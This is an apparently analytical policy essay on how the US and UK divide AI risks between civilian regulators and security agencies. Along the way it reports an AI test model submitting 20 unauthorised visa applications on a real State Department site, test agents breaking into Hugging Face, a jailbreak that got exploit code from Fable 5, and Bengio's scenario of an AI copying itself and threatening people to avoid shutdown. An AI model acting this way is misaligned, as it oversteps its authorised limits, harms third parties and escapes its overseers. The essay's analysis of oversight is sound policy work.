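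Gladstone divided the danger into weaponisation (misuse of AI for biological, chemical or cyber attacks) and loss of control. It argued that competition makes both worse. The first company to build human-level AI may collect most of the profits, so every company has a reason to move fast and little immediate reason to spend money on safety. If both risks share this cause, slowing the race should reduce both, and there is a case for one authority to manage them together.

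Gladstone proposed drastic measures. Congress would make it illegal to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. Companies would need the government's permission to train and release new models above a lower limit. Officials would urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, perhaps with prison sentences for offenders, and would tighten controls on the manufacture and export of AI chips.

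Gladstone's report supports the view that loss of control threatens national security. But it recommends that a new federal AI agency set the limits and impose the licensing rules, which are a regulator's powers, so it gives little support to the idea that defence or intelligence agencies should lead on this risk.

The report was also a contractor's opinion, not a finding by the security agencies, even though the State Department commissioned it. Its first page stated that the recommendations did not reflect the views of the department or the government, and the department did not tell TIME whether it had added AI to its list. Greg Allen of CSIS thought the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the proposed ban on large training runs. Gladstone's business was briefing officials about AI, and parts of the report urged the government to spend heavily on such education. None of this makes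 the report's analysis wrong.

Bengio, in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, made a broader case to the Aspen Strategy Group, an American policy forum. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with human-level ability across a wide range of mental skills. Bengio described four threats from AGI and the still more capable systems that might follow:

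- Adversaries could use it for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction.
- Personalised persuasion could undermine democratic processes.
- Whoever controlled the first superhuman system could become too powerful for the law to restrain.
- AI systems could escape human control.

His account of the last threat shows why security bodies might be able to help. Like Bostrom's paper clip machine, a capable system might try to keep itself running to pursue whatever goal it had. It could copy itself to poorly defended computers around the world, which would make it hard to switch off. It could also use cyberattacks, persuasion or threats to influence people. Once robots could do the work it needed people for, it might try to eliminate humans, perhaps with a new virus. No foreign government would be behind any of this, but security services already guard against network intrusions, influence campaigns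 and biological attacks, and some of their defences would work just as well against a machine.

The argument for giving existential risk to security bodies is strongest for responding to a system that has already escaped, and weaker for preventing the escape, which depends on how companies design and test their systems. Bengio's first remedy was urgent investment in AI with safety guarantees. He thought non-profit organisations with a public mission might be better suited to this work than companies. He also wanted liability rules for developers, treaties that inspectors could verify, and perhaps a partnership in which companies did advanced work under a secured government umbrella. Security bodies would have a large part in such a partnership, but he also called for new checks to prevent any single government from abusing the technology.

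Bengio insisted that governments deal with the four threats together. A country that raced to build AGI before its adversaries might reduce the threat from them but increase the threats to democracy and the risk of losing control of AGI. This is a reason not to give the whole problem to institutions whose main job is to stay ahead of adversaries, unless someone else can stop them when the race becomes the greater danger.

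Drexel and Withers of CNAS worried that public debate had split between the harms of biased systems and the possibility of extinction, so that security officials were overlooking the catastrophes in between. They wanted the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, among others, to examine more thoroughly what happens when AI is used in finance, biosecurity or nuclear command. Their framework treats loss of control as one of several technical failures that could contribute to a catastrophe. They also told security officials not to let a fixation on worst cases keep them from pioneering the technology. That advice is reasonable for a department with many other duties, but it would be odd for a body whose only job is to prevent extinction.

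### Whether anyone would own loss of control

The opposing worry is that security bodies would accept responsibility for existential risk but address only weapons, hacking and foreign rivals. Loss of control would formally be part of their job, but nobody would be working on it. This might happen without any bad faith, because their staff know how to track enemies, capability tests are most informative about what an enemy could do with a model, and their laws and budgets already cover such work.

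American policy in 2026 gives the worry some support. The Congressional Research Service observes that Executive Order 14409, which singles out models for special attention because of their cyber capabilities, continues an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security. The Service's example of a safety concern is making systems follow human values, and its example of a security concern is protecting AI from external threats such as cyberattacks. An official who thought only about protecting AI from outside threats would have no reason to ask whether the system itself might be the danger. The Service also notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model. The government was therefore willing to act forcefully against a model, but the capabilities the Service mentions in this case were again in hacking.

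However, the wording of one order is limited evidence. An order about cybersecurity will naturally focus on cyberattacks, and the president can issue another on a different subject. The Service calls the shift "apparent" and does not claim that the government has stopped working on loss of control.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of Gladstone, began briefing officials about AI risks in 2021. They told TIME that many officials agreed the risks were significant but said another team or department was responsible for them. This is the brothers' own account, and it concerns AI risks generally, but it shows how a danger can go unmanaged even when officials agree that it exists. The office that eventually took an interest did so because it worked on weapons.

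Several facts suggest that security institutions can take loss of control at least somewhat seriously. The same weapons office paid for a report that gave loss of control as much prominence as weaponisation. UK AISI has continued to study loss of control since "security" replaced "safety" in its name. NSPM-11 requires the AI systems that American security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and generals who depend on an AI system have an interest in being able to stop it.

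These examples also have limits. Commissioning a report is much easier than acting on it. UK AISI belongs to a civilian ministry, so its work shows that a body with a security label can study the problem, but not that an intelligence service would. NSPM-11's requirement covers the agencies' own systems. As summarized by the Congressional Research Service, neither June 2026 directive assigns any agency to stop a private company's model from escaping its developers' control. The gap is therefore mainly in agencies' instructions, and a president or Congress could fill it by naming loss of control in an agency's mandate, funding the work, and requiring tests of whether systems resist correction as well as whether they can hack.

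Better instructions would not remove the conflict between safety and rivalry. Barnett and Scher compared several paths governments might take. In a "US National Project", the US government races to build advanced AI and dominate its development worldwide. In a "Light-Touch" path, private companies continue with little interference. Barnett and Scher rated the risk of misuse as low under the national project and high under the lighter approach, because a central project could keep dangerous models away from terrorists. But they rated the risk of losing control as high under both, and the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule as high under the national project and medium under the lighter approach. These ratings are the judgement of two people who favour a halt, and a security agency could take charge of existential risk without joining a race. Still, the ratings suggest that secrecy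 and central control help most against misuse, which security bodies already understand best.

Sears later studied why states have so often failed to act on threats to all of humanity. The summary of his dissertation in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this "macrosecuritization failure" and identifies consensus or rivalry among the great powers as the main factor in whether states succeed. If AI follows the same pattern, an American agency with a perfect mandate to prevent loss of control could still fail because China was building the same kind of system, and each government's security advisers would have good reasons to advise against stopping first.

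## How the United States divided the work in 2025 and 2026

No American statute divides AI dangers between regulators and security bodies. The arrangement as of December 2026 grew out of executive orders, hurried decisions about individual models, and laws in a few states. Security agencies gained a larger role during 2026, mostly because new models had become good at hacking.

### The testing centre and its three names

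The federal government's main centre for testing AI models opened under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards institute (NIST). NIST made voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers.

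President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI on the day he took office in January 2025. His administration kept the institute and renamed it CAISI later that year. In September 2026 Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

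Despite the new names, the centre kept testing models for dangerous knowledge. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a test that the centre developed with Scale AI. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for legitimate or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best answered about two thirds. Models often identified an answer as open to misuse but gave it anyway. Scale's head of policy said the government chose chemistry when the company asked which area of national security to start with.

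The centre has little money for this work and cannot require developers to hand over a model. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, puts the centre's annual budget at $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for UK AISI. The article adds that no federal law or regulation requires AI developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities.

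### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Much of it is ordinary cyber defence. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening their own networks and helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better tools. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and critical infrastructure operators could voluntarily work with the government to find and confirm software flaws and distribute fixes. The order gives no reason for choosing the Treasury to lead this, though banks are an obvious target for AI-assisted theft. The Congressional Research Service noted that the department had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its next budget.

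Section 3 deals with frontier models. It gave three departments 60 days to set up a procedure: the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks) and Homeland Security (acting through its cyber defence agency, CISA). The procedure has four steps:

1. The three departments develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures how well a model can hack, and set the score at which a model needs special attention.
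2. The director of the NSA decides whether a particular model reaches that threshold and is a "covered frontier model". The director must consult CISA and two White House advisers, but the decision belongs to the NSA.
3. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies can use the model to repair their systems early.

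Suppose a company plans to give a new model to a group of banks on 1 March. During development, it could ask the government whether the model qualifies. If the NSA director decided that it did, the company could give government testers access from 30 January and discuss with officials which banks should get the model first. Breaking Defense (2026) described the 30 days as coming before publication, but the text counts them back from the release to partners, which usually happens earlier. The text also sets 30 days as a maximum rather than a minimum.

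The company could also decline to take part. Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers stayed out, if the criteria were too narrow, or if 30 days proved too short to find the risks. The departments' deadline was 1 August 2026. The government has not published the framework, which has caused a separate dispute.

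Commerce only consults on this procedure, through NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI. Formally, then, an intelligence agency decides which models are dangerous enough for special treatment, although CAISI, a civilian centre, has tested models from two of the leading companies for longer.

The procedure leaves out at least three things that anyone worried about existential risk would want to include:

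- **Biology.** The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help design a pathogen but was a mediocre hacker would not qualify.
- **Loss of control.** Nobody has to test whether a model deceives its testers or resists correction.
- **Systems used only inside a company.** A developer can ask about a model that is still under development, but the period of government access depends on a planned release. If the company keeps the model for its own research, there is no release date to count back from.

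These omissions matter less if the order is only a first step on cybersecurity. But no later order had filled them by December 2026.

### Two models the government held back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was open to the public and used smaller AI systems, called classifiers, to block requests related to hacking. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. It led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

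On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic needed a licence from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security before any foreign person could use them, even inside the United States, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access.

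Anthropic argued that the danger was slight. It said that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The company had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so outsiders can check the claim. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong. To resolve the dispute, it trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless programming requests.

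The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after users lost it.

The Fable 5 case showed a weakness in the order's promise not to require licences. That promise limits only what Section 3 authorises, and a later section preserves every power that departments already hold by law. Commerce used one of those powers to impose export controls on Anthropic's models ten days after Trump signed the order. For the weeks the controls were in force, the United States had something close to a licensing system for one company. When Commerce lifted them, Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable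 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reported.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 faced a shorter delay and no formal order. The company had been previewing the model to officials for about a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June, as Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported the next day. Quartz (2026) reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had requested the limited release. On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to about 20 partners, and Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

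OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request but did not want this to become the long-term default, because the arrangement kept good tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. CAISI then ran more tests, with OpenAI's technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The public got the model on 9 July. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* noted that this was sooner than the 30 days in Trump's order. Mint's *OpenAI set for broad GPT-5.6 rollout after US govt nod* described such decisions as made case by case rather than through a fixed approval system.

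In both episodes, civilian agencies did most of the publicly visible work. CAISI tested the models or their safeguards, and the Commerce Department gave the final approval. Anthropic also dealt with national security agencies in those months, so those agencies' advice may have mattered more than the public record shows. The NSA's procedure was not due until August.

The two cases also show how a civilian department can use a security power. Export controls exist partly to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries, and Commerce imposed them on Anthropic without first publishing a rule on jailbreaks that the company could have followed. Giving a power to a civilian department therefore doesn't guarantee the published standards people expect from a regulator.

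### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, after a meeting at which the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page White House accord on AI safety. The companies promised internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by their boards, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

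Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Force. The Hindustan Times listed three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. According to Fortune, the Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority.

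Its first case was minor. Anthropic had given a test model a practice copy of a US government form to fill in. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. The model had acted against its developer's intentions, but this was not loss of control because Anthropic could stop it. It happened during testing, which can take place long before the 30 days of government access in Trump's order.

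The Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". They did not cite a law requiring disclosure, and there is no general federal one. Still, the Fable 5 suspension might make companies reluctant to ignore the warning.

On 15 October the Force held its first formal meeting and adopted a charter. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that this gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027. Michael took charge of designing a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The next day NIST, the NSA and CISA jointly published voluntary advice for developers on preparing for and responding to incidents.

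Under its charter, as the press described it, the Force is to consider whether the law should require companies to report security breaches. Its final report to Trump is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. The Force also agreed to commission a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last two are among the gaps in Executive Order 14409. The study could lead to new duties for security or civilian agencies, but by the White House's account the Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

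The Force does not appear to have published any findings by December, two months before its deadline. Democrats in Congress doubted it would achieve much. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. Clayton, an intelligence chief, has said he expects methods of governing AI to emerge through discussion, and pointed to how two civilian regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve, manage risk.

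### The Justice Department and the Pentagon

The Justice Department set up its own task force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. The National Law Review lists its six tasks:

- organising the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI;
- preventing its offices from getting in the way of one another's cases;
- recommending enforcement priorities;
- acting as the department's contact with the Super Intelligence Force;
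- taking over the work of an AI task force from January 2026 and coordinating the lawsuits that the department itself brings about AI;
- writing guidance on prosecutions and company compliance, and advising on legislation.

Two senior Justice Department officials lead the task force, with members from the FBI and the department's National Security Division. Its targets include foreign governments that misuse AI as well as individuals and companies that use it for fraud, so it handles both a security threat and a present harm. Under the memorandum, prosecutors are also expected to notify the task force, when it asks, before they open AI investigations or bring charges. That should help them share what they know, though a National Law Review article suggests it may slow investigations. None of the six tasks covers harm that an AI system causes without a human wrongdoer.

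One defence body does have instructions to consider much more advanced systems. Congressional negotiators added a provision to the fiscal 2026 defence bill requiring the Pentagon to form a panel on the military implications of artificial general intelligence by 1 April, DefenseScoop (2025) reported. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* makes the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff the panel's co-chairs. Their first duty is to write a policy on evaluating and adopting such systems. The panel gives generals a reason to ask whether they could control an AI that they used themselves, but it is a much weaker basis for supervising the companies that build AI for everyone else.

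### The FTC and the state laws

The FTC can demand documents from companies and sue them for deceptive or unfair conduct, so it is the obvious federal body to pursue many present harms. Reuters reported on 30 September 2026, in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry. Axios reported that the inquiry concerned AI safety and had begun weeks earlier. It may end without any action, but it suggests that the federal consumer regulator sees its role as extending beyond scams and misleading advertisements. Unusually, Ferguson, who oversees the inquiry as FTC chairman, is also a vice chair of the Force, where he helps an intelligence chief persuade the same companies to report their failures voluntarily.

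State governments have gone further and made civilian authorities responsible for catastrophic risk. California has SB 53, New York has the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three measures. All three apply to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and impose the heaviest duties on companies with large revenues. They define catastrophic risk as a risk of deaths, serious injuries or major property damage from a single incident. SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

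A large developer must publish a document that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its model weights, and decides when to use a model internally. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. If something goes badly wrong, it must tell the state. The deadline is 72 hours in New York and Illinois. In California it is 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may soon die or be seriously hurt. California developers report these incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which also deals with earthquakes and wildfires. Fines reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. Illinois also requires independent audits.

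These laws cover some of what Executive Order 14409 omits. They apply to models that a company uses internally, and they require companies to report incidents in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. Such deception is an early sign of possible loss of control, and companies report it to civilian state officials rather than to an intelligence agency.

However, the states' powers depend on the definitions in their laws. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recounts that OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and that California officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold. States also lack the federal government's access to classified intelligence. California officials could fine the developer of a dangerous model for breaking SB 53, but they could not easily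 find out whether a foreign government had stolen a copy.

### Preemption and the November elections

Congress can pass a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. AI companies generally favour preemption. Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has passed very little on AI, so preemption could leave the companies with hardly any rules. In 2025 some members of Congress tried to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, later cut to five. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the plan from a budget bill.

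In December 2025 Trump also ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. That group was announced in January 2026. The department's new task force, which coordinates prosecutions for AI-enabled fraud, has since taken over the group's work, so it may also sue states over their own protections.

In June 2026, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft of the Great American AI Act, a narrower attempt at preemption. For three years, it would prevent states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, which would probably affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 most. States could still enforce laws about how people use AI. For example, a state could regulate how companies offer chatbots to the public, but it would be less clear whether it could require a company to train a chatbot differently.

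The draft would replace the state rules with similar federal ones. Developers would report serious incidents to CAISI, licensed private auditors would examine the largest companies every six months, and the Secretary of Commerce could write detailed rules. Fines could reach $1 million a day. Companies would no longer have to report a model that deceived its developer to evade controls, which is a warning sign of loss of control. But they would have to report some dangerous incidents before any harm occurred, which the state laws do not require.

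Both sides in this dispute would leave responsibility for catastrophic risk with civilian bodies rather than the NSA or the Pentagon. State officials would keep that responsibility if the states win, while the draft would move most of it to the Commerce Department if it became law.

The November 2026 elections changed the prospects for federal AI legislation. According to Rob Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Wiblin hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that regards AI as one of the world's most pressing problems. Most bills need 60 votes to get past delaying tactics in the Senate, so Democrats could pass an AI bill with four Republican votes. A Republican preemption bill would need at least 16 Democratic votes.

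Trump can still veto what Congress passes, and Democrats would need about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. Wiblin thinks it would be hard to get those votes for a strong AI law, but that there might be enough for laws that protect employees who report dangers, require companies to report incidents to Congress, and stop the theft of model weights. He also suggests attaching AI rules to the spending bills that Congress has to pass. He wants such laws, so his forecast may be optimistic, though he names several Republican senators who have already pushed for action. The new Congress does not meet until January 2027.

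### How closely this resembles the proposal

The table shows who had the clearest responsibility for each danger in December 2026.

| Danger | Main bodies | What they can require of a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | FTC and Justice Department | Documents, and penalties through the courts |
| Hacking with advanced models | NSA, CISA and Treasury | Nothing under Executive Order 14409; Commerce can impose export controls |
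| Chemical and biological misuse | CAISI tests for chemistry; the president's science advisers are to study biosecurity | Nothing at federal level beyond ordinary criminal law and export controls |
| Catastrophe or loss of control at a developer | California now, New York from January 2027, and Illinois under SB 315 | Published safety plans and reports of serious incidents |
| Human extinction | No body by name | Nothing specific |

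The American arrangement differs from the first part of the proposal, which would have regulators concentrate on present harms. The strongest binding duties on catastrophic risk come from state civilian laws, and the FTC's inquiry reportedly concerns safety in general.

The second part, that security bodies should lead on existential risk, is closer to what the United States has done. An intelligence chief leads the federal task force on AI, a Pentagon official is designing its incident reports, and the NSA decides which models are dangerously good at hacking. But these officials are mainly responsible for cyberattacks and the misuse of AI by hostile people. The study of "model control and accountability" may extend that responsibility to loss of control. Until someone acts on the study, the security bodies are in a position to lead on existential risk but are not yet doing so.

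The United States has not adopted the third part, separation. The FTC chairman serves under the Director of National Intelligence on the Force, fraud prosecutors share a task force with national security lawyers, and NIST publishes advice jointly with the NSA. Both kinds of institution were also involved in the Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 cases. Officials treated the models as security problems, then relied on a civilian centre with a $15 million budget to test them.

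## How the United Kingdom, the European Union and China divide it

The United Kingdom has come closer than the United States to dividing the work as the proposal describes. Its existing regulators deal with discrimination, privacy and unfair treatment, while a separate institute with close ties to the security agencies studies the most serious risks. The European Union covers both kinds of risk in one law, which civilian authorities enforce. In China, the same party and state bodies handle both, and they treat most AI problems as security issues.

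### Britain's regulators

Britain has no general AI law and no AI regulator. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counted at least 13 regulators with responsibilities that touch on AI in February 2026. Four of them cover much of the ground:

- The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, including the rules on decisions that a computer makes about a person.
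- Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act against platforms that fail to deal with illegal content.
- The Competition and Markets Authority acts against companies that abuse their market power or mislead consumers.
- The Financial Conduct Authority supervises how banks, insurers and lenders treat their customers.

Suppose a bank's software rejects loan applicants from one ethnic group. The Financial Conduct Authority can ask whether the bank treated its customers fairly, and the ICO can ask whether it used their data lawfully. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law, may also look into it. All three would deal mainly with the bank and might never contact the company that built the software, even if it had sold the same faulty product to ten other lenders.

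Parliament's cross-party Joint Committee on Human Rights regards this as a serious gap. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, a summary of its September 2026 report, the committee complained that British law mostly applies when someone uses an AI system, so responsibility falls on the user rather than the designer. Regulators cannot test a system before its release, or block the release if they consider the system too dangerous.

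The ICO was less worried about its own field, and told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. Lord Harper, a member of the previous Conservative government, defended the arrangement in a Lords debate in June 2026, which Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces. He wanted existing regulators to apply common principles, balanced against their duties to support growth and innovation, and opposed a single AI regulator.

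### What changed when "safety" became "security"

UK AISI opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced its new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

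In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) said his department was addressing bias in other ways, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports technical and social remedies for discrimination, and a programme on AI assurance, which means checking that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. A challenge programme can produce useful tools but cannot require companies to use them, so the duty to act against biased systems stayed with the regulators.

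The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted specialists who criticised the change, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society. Kyle had already said that the AI Security Institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. If Kyle and Hogarth were right, people who suffer discrimination lost little from the renaming, though it did make it harder for the institute to take up their problems later.

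The renaming divided AI problems differently from the proposal. The institute gained a new team to study fraud and child sexual abuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry, although both are present harms with identifiable victims. Biased decisions are also a present harm, but they were assigned elsewhere. The institute's listed topics all involve a criminal or an enemy. A government that sorts AI problems this way will separate malicious harms from careless ones, regardless of severity or timing.

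Loss of control fits badly into such a scheme because it can happen without anyone intending harm, but Kyle included it. He cited the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by Bengio, and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He admitted that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, but said the government could not ignore them.

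In April 2025 the institute published RepliBench, which tests whether an AI system could copy itself without permission. It breaks the task into steps, such as obtaining money, computing power and the model's weights, and keeping the copy running. A model that fails at any necessary step cannot yet copy itself, so the results can give warning before an escape becomes possible. The tests do not measure whether a model that could copy itself would try to.

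By November 2026 the institute's advice had become much more urgent. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported on the institute's letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The letter said that present safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The institute also believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee them, partly because companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models. Burnham had the letter published, so a body with "security" in its name warned the public directly about loss of control. An intelligence agency would more likely have kept such advice secret.

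### An institute without powers

UK AISI works closely with security bodies but is not one itself. Its partners include the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. In July 2026 Burnham moved the institute from the science department to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the work of other ministries. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI in public services moved with it. The institute is now closer to the prime minister and also to officials whose job is to spread AI through government.

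Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in October 2026 that the institute employed more than 100 technical specialists. Figures in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report, imply an annual budget of about $80 million, a little below Delo's figure. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the October 2026 budget added £120 million and also provided £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab to detect and track biological threats.

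But developers deal with the institute voluntarily. It has no statutory power to make a company hand over a model or documents, impose conditions or delay a release. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, described several weeks of talks with AI laboratories and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks succeeded, and the institute's scientists were soon testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A regulator with a legal right to inspect models would not have needed the talks, at least with companies under its jurisdiction.

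A second weakness is that the institute's access may depend on the American government, which takes part in those talks. Most of the leading developers are American, and under Executive Order 14409 they choose their early partners together with officials in Washington. If those officials objected to sharing a model, the institute might not get it. Parliament could give the institute a right to test models before they are sold in Britain, but companies might then release them late there, or not at all.

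Narayan also said in the statement that the institute, the NCSC and the culture and digital department were working out how the government should respond if AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, caused serious harm. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) explained that this planning was needed because an incident involving agents could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. The civilian testers and the cyber defenders are planning together, which the proposal's third claim would make difficult.

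The government was also considering changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords. The bill sets rules for essential services such as hospitals, power and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers. Ministers wanted it to deal better with loss of control, and perhaps to require reports of near misses, but they did not commit to any particular duty. If the duties fall only on operators of essential services, a hospital might have to report an AI system that misbehaved on its network, while a developer that saw the same behaviour in its laboratory would not have to.

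### The call for a single regulator

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants to replace voluntary cooperation with law. Its report of 14 September 2026 recommended an AI bill with obligations that increase with the risk, and a single, independent oversight body with power to enforce them. By Mondaq's account, the body would:

- receive complaints about AI from the public;
- test systems, and approve high-risk ones before anyone could sell or use them;
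- stop a launch or order a product off the market if it found an unacceptable risk;
- publish binding codes of practice and punish companies that broke them;
- order remedies for individuals without making them pay for expensive court cases.

The committee began with present harms involving discrimination, privacy and the right to challenge a decision, but it ended by recommending a ban on developing very powerful systems, such as artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, which might be able to escape effective human control. It also wanted UK AISI to have a basis in law and developers of powerful models to be required to submit new ones for testing. The human rights inquiry thus recommended stronger measures against loss of control than the security side of the British government had proposed.

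The plan has practical difficulties. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, an article for the law firm Brabners, warned that a central body could lack specialist knowledge of how different industries use AI. A hospital's diagnostic software and a solicitor's research tool can fail in different ways. They added that an act would take too long to draft and bring into force to deal with the immediate harms. The first objection is weaker if the existing regulators keep their own fields and the new body handles developers, whose models are used in every industry. The committee's complaint about fragmented law suggests that the plan would still have to specify which authority prevails when two disagree.

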